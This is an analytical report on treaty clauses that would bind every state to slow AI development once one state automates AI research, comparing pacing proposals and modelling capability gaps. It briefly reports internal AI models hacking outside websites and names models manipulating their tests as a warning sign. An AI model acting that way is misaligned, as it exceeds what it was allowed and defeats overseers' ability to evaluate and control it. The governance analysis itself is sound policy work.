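# Treaty clauses that bind every party when one state reaches an AI research automation milestone

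## The fear of being bound first and the clause that answers it

A joint activation clause is a treaty term that triggers obligations for every signatory when the first of them hands over an agreed share of its AI research to AI systems. The obligations would slow or limit further development of advanced AI, and they would start on the same day for all signatories, including those that had not reached that share. No treaty now in force appears to contain such a clause. The idea is part of a wider discussion of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems advance, without necessarily halting them.

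The clause addresses one obstacle to pacing. A government that would accept slower progress for everyone may still refuse to slow down first because it expects its rivals to catch up or pull ahead in the meantime.

### Why some would wait for a milestone

AI research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work of developing better AI systems. Engineers and scientists at AI companies do this work every day when they write the code that trains a model, choose and run experiments, and use the results to decide what to change. According to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank Center for American Progress, one leading company has said that its models already contribute to this work.

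Automating AI research differs from automating bookkeeping because a better AI system may also be a better AI researcher, and so may shorten the wait for its own successor. The extreme case, in which an AI model improves itself without human help, is called recursive self-improvement. Nobody knows how strong this feedback would be, since even a very clever researcher needs time and computer chips to run experiments.

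*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, starts from this uncertainty. It has 1,386 signatures from employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outgrow people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the U.S. government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want governments and industry to have the option to buy time, but the letter includes no milestone or duty to slow down and doesn't define the mechanisms of pacing.

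The case for waiting until a milestone, rather than imposing limits at signature, is mainly that immediate limits would delay useful products for the sake of a danger that many officials consider remote, and that officials disagree about timing. A duty that starts only at a milestone does not restrict development before then, so an official who thinks automated research is decades away gives up little by signing, while one who expects it next year gets a commitment that is already in place when it matters. The interval also leaves time to work out inspection, which nobody could improvise during a sudden acceleration. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, made a similar point in a comment on the letter, saying that the tools have to exist before anyone needs them.

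A milestone clause gives no protection until a party reaches the milestone, and the danger may arrive earlier. The Center for American Progress argues that models could outstrip human control well before they can improve themselves. It cites July 2026 disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that internal models had hacked outside websites. The companies paused training on their new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. The clause would not have covered those incidents unless a party had already reached the milestone. This objection is serious but does not defeat the clause, though it does mean that an AI safety agreement would need other provisions too.

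### Individual and joint activation

Any clause of this type has four parts. The *milestone* is the agreed degree of AI research automation. The *finding* is the formal determination that a state has crossed the milestone, made by whoever has that power under the treaty. The *duties* might be a freeze (no advance beyond a party's current level), a rate limit (a maximum pace of advance) or a ceiling (a maximum level). The *release* is whatever ends the duties, such as an expiry date, a joint decision, a withdrawal or some stated condition.

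Under *individual activation*, a state takes on the treaty's duties only after a finding that it has crossed the milestone. Under *joint activation*, a finding that one state has crossed it binds every party at once.

Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty with a rate limit, and an American company reaches the milestone first. Under individual activation, the US government must then hold its companies to the permitted pace, while Chinese companies continue at full speed, helped by whatever they can learn from American work. Eventually Chinese companies reach the milestone too and the limit applies to them, but by then the gap between the countries has narrowed or closed. An American negotiator can foresee this and has good reason not to sign.

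With joint activation, the finding that an American company has reached the milestone starts the rate limit in both countries on the same day. Chinese companies must slow down too, even though none of them has reached the milestone. If a Chinese company had reached it first, American companies would also have had to slow down.

The change of rule has two effects, which do not fall equally on the two states. The *shared safety gain* is the reduction in common danger that a state gets because its rival comes under the duties at the first crossing instead of later. The *catch-up value* is the advantage that passes from the follower (the state behind) to the leader (the state closest to the milestone or past it) because the follower can no longer use the interval to close the gap. In the example, the United States gains both. China gives up the catch-up value, so anything it gets in return must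 come from the reduced danger or another part of the bargain. The rule treats the two countries identically on paper, but that does not guarantee they end up equally well off.

### The same worry in Washington and Beijing

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, expressed the American version of the fear at a public event on September 8, 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress observes that the remark leaves open whether Chinese cooperation would change the American calculation.

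Joint activation would help to tell the two concerns apart. If Washington's worry is that China would keep going, a rule that stops both countries on the same day removes it. If Washington wants to stay ahead whatever China does, equal timing is not enough, and it will also care how the duties affect its lead. Bessent's later comments partly suggest the second concern. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in an interview on November 20 he called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Someone who holds that view could still accept a clause that kept the lead roughly where it was, but would be much harder to persuade to accept one that let China draw level.

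Around the start of September, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a near counterpart to Bessent's remark, a post that observers widely took as a signal of Beijing's conditions for the coming talks. As the Center for American Progress relays it, the post laid down two principles. Any discussion must separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and Washington must show that its rules bind American companies just as firmly before it proposes them to China. The post reflects recognisably the same worry as Bessent's remark, in this case that China will accept restrictions while American companies, above all Anthropic, go on as before.

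The match is not exact, because the post was about restrictions on releasing models and about disclosing risks, not the pace of automated research, and a broadcaster's post does not commit any government to anything. The Center for American Progress also thinks the United States has largely met the demand already. Washington had by then restricted releases of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, while exempting Chinese open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) from its licensing arrangements. This reply seems only half convincing, because the administration has kept the arrangements secret, so they can do little to reassure Beijing.

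The first of the two principles may matter more for a joint activation clause. A Chinese negotiator would want to know whether a milestone in AI research automation marks a real danger or just the point at which the Americans would like everyone to stop. A follower would be "bound first" in the sense that the duties would reach it at an earlier stage of its development than they reached the leader. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection by scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing, support cooperation on AI safety and say that some risks are too large for any country to handle alone. Xiao also writes that no major power wants to fall behind, and objects to treating all of AI governance as technological containment. A clause that held China in second place would invite that objection.

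China still has reason to consider joint activation. The Center for American Progress infers that the Communist Party probably thinks an uncontrollable model is most likely to come from an American company rushing out a product under pressure from competitors and investors. If so, China should value a duty that slows American companies at the milestone. If an American company crossed first, individual activation would also impose that duty, without binding China. But an American government that reasons as Bessent did in September would probably never sign a treaty with individual activation, so China may have to accept joint activation to have any chance of getting the American duty.

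### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials first met for government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place that September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States.

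Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced two arrangements. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes them as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House version is substantively the same but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain.

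According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a blogger's account of the talks, the United States and China had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, or whether one side may set the threshold for an alert by itself. China insists on reciprocity so that the United States does not end up controlling the definition. The same account describes the hotline as a way to handle collisions, not to restrain the race. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a Chinese state-media account, set out an agenda for November that began with a shared definition of major risk and then covered rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report. If the two governments cannot yet agree on what warrants a hotline call, they are some way from agreeing on a finding that slows both countries' AI companies.

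The leaders' November meeting produced less than this agenda. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Bessent had earlier described a Shenzhen dialogue in which the two countries would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. Two days before the leaders met, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

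Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The main AI result Bessent reported was an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on November 28 that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. It is unclear whether the separate AI dialogue met. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as set for November. According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), the two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in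 Miami in December.

The governments also differ on the proper forum. At the Shenzhen gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel, and says in Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) that it will also keep talking to Washington. A treaty between the two countries alone would fit Trump's position better than a worldwide one, but every other state could then reach the milestone without consequence.

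The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30, 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement on AI, called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The published terms of these initiatives contain no joint activation clause and no duty to slow AI development. The letter calls for tools, the US–China arrangements provide for talks and warnings, and the Compact is still a list of subjects.

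Even if states negotiated such a clause, binding them all at the same time would leave two problems. First, if the leader is far ahead when it reaches the milestone, identical duties might keep the follower behind for as long as they last, and the follower might then prefer no treaty. Second, the leader might conceal that it has reached the milestone, since it holds the best evidence and a finding would slow its own companies. Joint activation gives the leader less reason to hide this than individual activation would, because its rival has to slow down too. But the leader still has some reason to stay silent, because it can then keep advancing without any limit.

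## Proposals that use a shared trigger

The published AI proposal most similar to joint activation applies to companies rather than states. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a five-step process for developers of the most capable models. Developers first test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. Researchers then analyse the capability and put precautions in place. Developers resume work only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

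The central idea of joint activation is that a company that had never built a dangerous model would stop because a competitor had built one. The trigger can include automated research but is broader. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists AI development among the capabilities that the tests may cover, alongside deception, cyberattacks and self-replication.

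Alaga and Schuett considered four versions. Companies might pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, share an auditor and pause whenever any of the auditor's clients had a model that failed, or be required to pause by law. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, above all antitrust law, since competitors who agree to hold back their work can look like a cartel. A treaty would largely remove the antitrust obstacle because governments would impose the pause. But states have no obvious equivalent to the auditor that rival companies can share.

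### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In a November 2024 article for Time, Otto Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed that countries, including at least the United States and China, agree to "halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set this threshold. The proposal builds on "if-then commitments", promises that take effect only if AI systems turn out to have a specified dangerous capability.

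This is joint activation in form, because the trigger is the state of AI in general and every signatory has to act on it, but Barten's exemption from the halt could make it work much more like individual activation. A laboratory could go on developing a general-purpose model if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which the article gives as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. A follower whose models were plainly weaker might meet that test when the leader could not, and could then keep training and close the gap.

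A second article, Barten's *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* (2025), kept the general trigger and added that China must join the international network of institutes, which had not included China. Barten presented the treaty as a way to address the fear of regulating alone and uncertainty about when the danger will arrive.

The full proposal is narrower than the articles. Scholefield, Martin and Barten recommend a threshold on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Safety institutes would test every model above the threshold at intervals during its development. If they decide that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states must ensure that "its development is paused", where "its" refers to the model. A developer with a different model, whether in the same country or the rival one, can continue until the institutes reach the same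 conclusion about that model.

All the parties accept the same rule, but a finding that an American model is unacceptable places no restrictions on China. In this report's terms, the treaty has individual activation, applied to single models instead of whole states. The institutes could perhaps come close to a general halt by ruling similar models unacceptable one after another, but followers would keep working in the meantime.

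The proposal's supporters have sometimes described it more broadly. The paper's abstract says the institutes would have authority to pause "development" without specifying whose. In Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, Barten calls it a proposal to pause AI when the institutes find its risks unacceptable. The recommendations do not support the reading that every party would have to stop, though someone who knew only these summaries could reasonably expect that.

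The broad rule would require much more from the institutes than the narrow one. The most thorough tests need access to a model's inner workings, and Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own jurisdiction. The institutes would therefore have to accept one another's results. A mistake by the American institute would mostly hurt an American company under the narrow rule, but under the broad rule it would also halt Chinese companies, based on evidence that Chinese officials could not check themselves.

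False alarms are also likely. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot perform a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous outside the test. For example, a model that answers questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti wants tests demanding enough that a positive result would persuade policymakers to intervene, such as a randomised trial of whether people without expertise could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Because each false alarm would stop every party, a joint clause would need tests of that quality.

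The recommendations contain no rule for ending a pause. Presumably a developer could resume once the institutes were satisfied, which makes sense for a single model. It is much less clear what the institutes would require before two countries could resume.

### Stopping under the same conditions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, makes a case for collective action that is close to joint activation. Favaro and Clark argue that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries "agreeing to stop under the same conditions", with each able to verify that the others had stopped. One laboratory could pause alone tomorrow, but they think this would mainly change which company was in front. They expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

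"The same conditions" could mean that each laboratory stops when it meets a common rule, or that all of them stop when any one does. Favaro and Clark worry that a laboratory that continues while others pause could take the lead, which is a reason to prefer a simultaneous stop. Scientific American interpreted the proposal that way, noting that rivals would have to accept the same limits at the same time, with no treaty obliging them to. Favaro and Clark do not say which version they mean. They write that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they specify none of these.

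*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in China, also describes the proposal as a conditional, collective suspension that would happen simultaneously across countries. It infers that the suspension could not work without both the United States and China, and gives four reasons for doubting that it will happen.

The first is verification. Companies can train models out of sight in private data centres, and no independent body exists to check a claim to have slowed down. The commentary adds that AI is moving into classified settings, and cites the US Defense Department's agreements of May 2026 with eight technology firms. Those agreements cover the use of AI on military networks, not the training of new models, so they are weak evidence that training can be hidden. Favaro and Clark had already conceded that training runs are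 far easier to conceal than missile silos.

The speed of AI development is another difficulty. Arms control usually deals with stable technologies, but developers now update frontier models within months or weeks. Several generations of models could be released while diplomats negotiate, so a milestone based on today's systems could be obsolete by the time the treaty enters into force.

According to the commentary, thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source developers would remain outside any pause. This seems overstated as an objection to Anthropic's proposal, which concerned only well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier. Most small developers could not train a frontier model. The objection would be stronger if automated research became cheap enough for them to use.

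The last reason is motive. Anthropic filed draft papers for a stock market listing on June 1, three days before it published the report, and released two advanced models on June 9. The commentary notes that the company offered only a vague willingness to slow down itself, and reports one industry analyst's suspicion that Anthropic wanted to freeze a competition in which it was doing well. The timing proves little, because both a sincere company that feared being bound first and a cynical one that expected its rivals to refuse would make such a conditional offer. A clause with a defined trigger would be a better test of sincerity, since Anthropic would have to accept a duty that its own progress might trigger.

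### Early warnings and thresholds

By September, proposals were becoming more specific about the trigger. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argued that the two countries should negotiate when to slow AI development rather than how fast it may advance. They would agree on early warning signs in advance. If those signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development steps would slow or pause before anyone reached it.

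One of Wagman's suggested signs is rapid growth in how much AI research AI systems do on their own, which is almost exactly what the milestone covers. Others include attempts by models to manipulate their tests, an unusual jump in the use of computer chips, and practices that make it harder for humans to see what AI systems are doing. Early signs give parties more time to respond, but they are easier to dispute. For example, a sharp rise in chip use might come from a reckless training run or just from a popular product.

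Wagman's reasoning seems to support joint activation, since she too starts from the fear of slowing down while a rival continues. But in describing the brake, she refers only to signs that "we" are approaching a danger. If the signs appeared only in American laboratories, China would presumably have to brake as well, or the United States would be slowing down while its rival continued. A treaty would have to state China's obligation explicitly.

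The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, offered a definition of pacing aimed mainly at the US government. Analysts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, which could include new applications, wider use of existing models, or research that made further automation safer. Under this approach, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

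This duty is much less demanding than a halt, so it may be easier to accept. Like the case for a milestone over immediate limits, IFP's case for thresholds is partly political, because people who expect different degrees of automation might still agree on a threshold.

IFP's international recommendations are limited to preparation. It recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways of verifying compliance. It also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. These recommendations are compatible for an American official who wants more time, but China would see them differently. A follower gives up more by stopping if the lead is larger when the pause is triggered, so China would be negotiating over a pause while the United States worked to increase what China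 would lose by accepting it.

The proposal that most specifically ties a duty to a milestone is *How to pace the US frontier*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published soon after the July open letter. It recommends aggressive pacing from roughly the point it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Companies might then have to use at least 70% of their computing power to run models for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. They would also have to publish the code and results of their safety research. This would discourage them from passing off ordinary research as safety work, because their competitors would share the benefits. Alternatively, companies could be allowed to do AI research using only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

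These are rules for American companies. If China did not follow, the United States would lose part of its lead, but could speed up again if China threatened to overtake it. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so a domestic rule could gain perhaps a year. An international agreement might gain years or even decades.

Most of the proposed duties would carry over to a treaty, but agreeing on auditors would be harder, and each side would want deeper access to the other's companies. Preparation also matters more. The AI Futures Project thinks each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time if the milestone came before inspectors were in place. A joint clause could therefore be easy or extremely hard to obey, depending on what the parties had built between signing the treaty and the clause taking effect.

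### Amodei's three steps

The best-known plan for pacing, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, has three steps rather than a shared trigger. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) first proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in order.

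Amodei's plan adds participants in stages, from one company to an industry to the world. A joint activation clause would instead fix the participants at the start and take effect when a specified event occurs. Under the plan, no event in an American laboratory automatically creates a duty for China. The plan could still support such a clause, since its embedded evaluators are the people most likely to notice when a laboratory reaches the milestone. Amodei also raises the obstacle that Alaga and Schuett identified, writing that some useful forms of coordination among companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

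*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A treaty could adopt these limits as its duties. Amodei also argues that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first, and wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking coordination with China. This is in some tension with Anthropic's view in June that the world would benefit from having the option to pause. Under Amodei's November position, a clause would have to limit the rate of development rather than freeze it.

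Critics have focused on who would do the enforcing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) compares the evaluators unfavourably with the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent. The government requires banks to accept supervisors on site and backs them with large fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to be either outmatched or hoping for a job at the company they assess. He also thinks every measure in the plan would benefit Anthropic.

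The first criticism is not entirely fair, since Amodei's September essay called on governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and the November essay proposed legislation. But it does point to a serious problem for a treaty. If a finding by these evaluators would also slow down China, Beijing will ask who pays them and who can dismiss them. Evaluators whose access depends on the company's goodwill would be poorly placed to make a finding that binds a rival state.

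### An agreement with no trigger

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would restrict AI development from the start instead of waiting for a milestone. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council and try to bring in every other country.

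The draft prohibits any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Because better algorithms could still make small models more capable, the draft also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence. To make the limits checkable, it bans groups of more than 16 high-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

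Under a ceiling of this kind, nobody has to prove that a state has automated its research, and no state can delay its duties by hiding the fact, although it might still hide a training run. The restrictions would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. They acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead, forgo some useful AI and impose costs on industry, and that the political will for it does not exist.

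Scher and colleagues would probably object to a milestone clause mainly because it starts too late. They want to halt progress before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research, because they think such a system might produce vastly superhuman AI within months or a few years. They also warn that delay makes any agreement harder to verify, as chips spread and supply chains become less concentrated. They do not think anyone can reliably say how far away the threshold is.

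The AI Futures Project favours a milestone but acknowledges that, by the time everyone agrees companies have reached Automated Coder, those companies may already have passed more dangerous milestones, or the government may have changed its mind about acting.

These objections are strongest against a milestone set at full automation with no preparation beforehand, and weaker against a lower milestone with chip tracking and inspection already running when a state reaches it. Scher and colleagues offer a staged route to their final agreement. Another proposal, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), describes a middle course in which countries first build the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, and may later use it for a global halt. That would address the worry about preparation, but it would leave the decision to stop until later, when a government that was ahead might refuse.

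The table compares the designs that attach a particular duty to a trigger or a start date.

| Design | What sets it off | Who decides | Whom it binds | Duty | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett | A model fails danger tests | Developers or an auditor | All participating developers | Pause related work | Agreed safety thresholds |
| Barten in Time | AI too close to loss of control | Safety institutes | All signatories | Halt potentially unsafe training | No general rule; exemption for models shown to be safe |
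| Scholefield and colleagues | Unacceptable risk from one model | Safety institutes | States, for that model only | Pause the model | No rule |
| IFP | Threshold on risky automated research | Left open in the definition | American companies | Move resources to applications or safety | Implicitly, when more automation is safe |
| AI Futures Project | Roughly Automated Coder | US government, with auditors | American companies, ideally other countries later | Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | Government adjusts the shares |
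| Scher and colleagues | Nothing; duties apply from the start | US–China Executive Council | All coalition states | Ceiling on training and limits on research | When superintelligence can be safe |

### What no design yet supplies

Negotiators could borrow many parts of such a clause from existing proposals. The AI Futures Project proposes a milestone in AI research automation and numerical duties, Barten and his colleagues propose a network of institutes to make findings, and Alaga and Schuett propose a rule that extends one developer's pause to the others. But none of these proposals includes a rule that binds every other state when one state crosses an automation milestone. Barten's first article comes closest, but its trigger is loss of control in general.

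Safety institutes could judge models, but the Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the American and Chinese institutes. The parties might manage without one if each finding paused only a single model. If a finding triggered duties in both countries, they would need to know which institute's opinion prevailed and whether the duties applied during the dispute.

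No design compensates a follower for the catch-up value it would lose. Scholefield and colleagues discuss incentives to join a treaty and consider trade and the sharing of AI's benefits the most promising, but they don't tie these incentives to the size of the lead or to the moment when the duties begin. A follower could receive the same benefits whether it was two months or two years behind when the duties began.

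The condition for ending a pause is the hardest part to adapt to a treaty. *Coordinated Pausing* uses safety thresholds to determine when a developer may resume, but two states at different levels might reach such thresholds at different times. If each state could resume when its own models were safe enough, the follower might restart first, and the leader would again face the fear that made it want a joint clause. If both had to wait until the leader's models were safe enough, the follower would stay paused because of a danger in the leader's laboratory.

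## Who is bound, when, and what it does to the gap between states

The rule missing from these proposals can be written as a formula. Let T(*i*) be the date state *i* would reach the milestone if no treaty held it back. Individual activation binds state *i* from T(*i*). Joint activation binds every state from the earliest of these dates, when the leading state would reach the milestone.

The leader's duties begin when it reaches the milestone under either rule. Joint activation only makes the follower's duties begin earlier, by however long it lags behind the leader. A state that would reach the milestone eight months after the leader, for example, takes on the duties eight months sooner than if they began when it reached the milestone itself. How much this changes the gap between the two states depends on the duty.

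### An example with two states

This example is the report's own, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose that a single scale could measure AI capability, and that two states each advance one unit a month. The leader reaches the milestone in month zero, when the follower is eight units behind. At its usual pace, the follower would reach it in month eight.

Without an agreement, automated research doubles the leader's pace to two units a month. By the time the follower reaches the milestone, the leader is 16 units ahead.

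The table shows the gap in month eight with no agreement and under three duties, assuming everyone complies from the day the duties begin. The rate limit is a quarter of a unit a month.

| Duty | Gap with individual activation | Gap with joint activation |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 16 | 16 |
| Freeze | 0 | 8 |
| Rate limit | 2 | 8 |
| Ceiling at the milestone | 0 | 0 |

A different speed-up would change only the first row, because these duties fix the leader's pace regardless of how fast it would otherwise have moved. Doubling is still a reasonable guess. The best available measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. AP (2026) reported the assessment's headline result as development about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential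 RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but argues that AI's share is less than half after counting growth in research computing power. The size of the gap depends only on the pace of progress, but the cause becomes important when the duty is a limit on computing power.

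### Whether the duty restrains the follower

Under a freeze with individual activation, the leader stops at the milestone while the follower continues, closing the eight-unit gap in month eight. Joint activation stops both states at once, so the gap stays at eight units. Individual activation eliminates the leader's lead but does not let the follower pass it, because the follower must also freeze when it reaches the milestone. The leader would fall behind only if the finding that the follower had reached the milestone came late or the follower ignored it.

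Under the rate limit with individual activation, the leader advances two units in eight months while the follower advances eight, which cuts the gap from eight units to two. With joint activation, both advance two units and the gap stays at eight. The follower had been eight months from the milestone but now needs 32 months to reach it, so the lead is unchanged in capability but four times as long in time.

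Individual activation has the opposite effect. The gap in capability shrinks to two units, but the follower still reaches each level eight months after the leader because both go through the same stages under the same limits. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether the same rate limit had preserved the lead. A treaty meant to keep relative positions unchanged would have to specify whether they are measured in capability or in time.

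The leader gives up more speed than the follower, although the follower's 32 months look harsh. The leader would have covered its next eight units in four months, and now also needs 32. Joint activation leaves the follower eight units behind the leader in capability, compared with 16 under no agreement. That may not be enough to persuade the follower to sign.

A looser limit, of the kind IFP has in mind, can make the choice of rule irrelevant. Suppose the limit were one and a half units a month. The leader would have to slow down, but the follower, at one unit a month, would already comply. Under either rule, the gap in month eight would be 12, or eight if the limit were exactly one unit a month. The leader needs joint activation only when the limit is stricter than the follower's current pace.

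A ceiling at the milestone has the same problem, but more severely. Joint activation binds both states on the day the leader crosses, but the leader must stop at once while the follower still has eight units of room below the ceiling and can use them at full speed. The two states follow the same paths as under a freeze with individual activation, so a leader that won joint activation in the negotiations but accepted a ceiling would have gained nothing.

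A higher ceiling would still let the follower catch up. If it were four units above the milestone, the leader would reach it in two months and the follower in ten. A ceiling below what both states can already do, such as the training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, would instead stop new training above that limit in both countries on the same day.

There is still a good argument for the ceiling. If the danger begins at the milestone, it is hard to justify stopping a state eight units below it on safety grounds. A freeze or a strict rate limit restrains the follower partly for the leader's benefit. The counterargument is that a ceiling results in two states on the edge of automated research instead of one, so there are two places where something could go wrong.

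Safety gates, which require a developer to meet a standard before continuing, can act like ceilings. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht 2026) lists them as one of three kinds of pacing, alongside limits on inputs and limits on speed, and recommends using all three in sequence. If both states had to pass the same safety test, a follower with weaker models might pass it easily, in which case the duty would apply to both states but delay only the leader.

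### A follower that copies the leader

The example assumes that the follower's pace doesn't depend on the leader. In reality followers learn from leaders, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of restraint between two countries, shows how much this could matter. In the model, the follower advances by *a* + *δG* each month, where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the capability gap, and *δ* is the share of the gap it closes each month by picking up the leader's knowledge. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to copy, so it slows down.

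If the leader halts, the follower catches up after (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months. In Gan's main case, which also lets research speed up over time, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from copying. It takes 12 months to catch up, compared with about six if it relied entirely on its own research. So the zeros in the table probably exaggerate how quickly a halted leader would lose its lead.

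The 12 months are an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, and the 81% is the value that makes the model reproduce them. Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on copying. But the reasoning is plausible, and the AI Futures Project argues similarly, without a model, that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. A duty on the leader alone would therefore slow the follower somewhat, and the leader would gain less from joint activation.

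Copying also gives a leader under a rate limit some protection. In the model, the leader stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research, however much the follower copies. At equal capability, that research runs at only about 13% of the leader's full speed. The leader could cut capability research from 50% of its computing power to less than 1% without falling behind, but it would lose almost all of its lead.

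During a mutual freeze the gap in capability stays fixed, but the computing power each country owns keeps growing, so a follower that later resumed work would have more chips to catch up with. Gan calculates that the time it would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the freeze to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. A gap held at eight units for two years would therefore give the leader less security than it did at the start.

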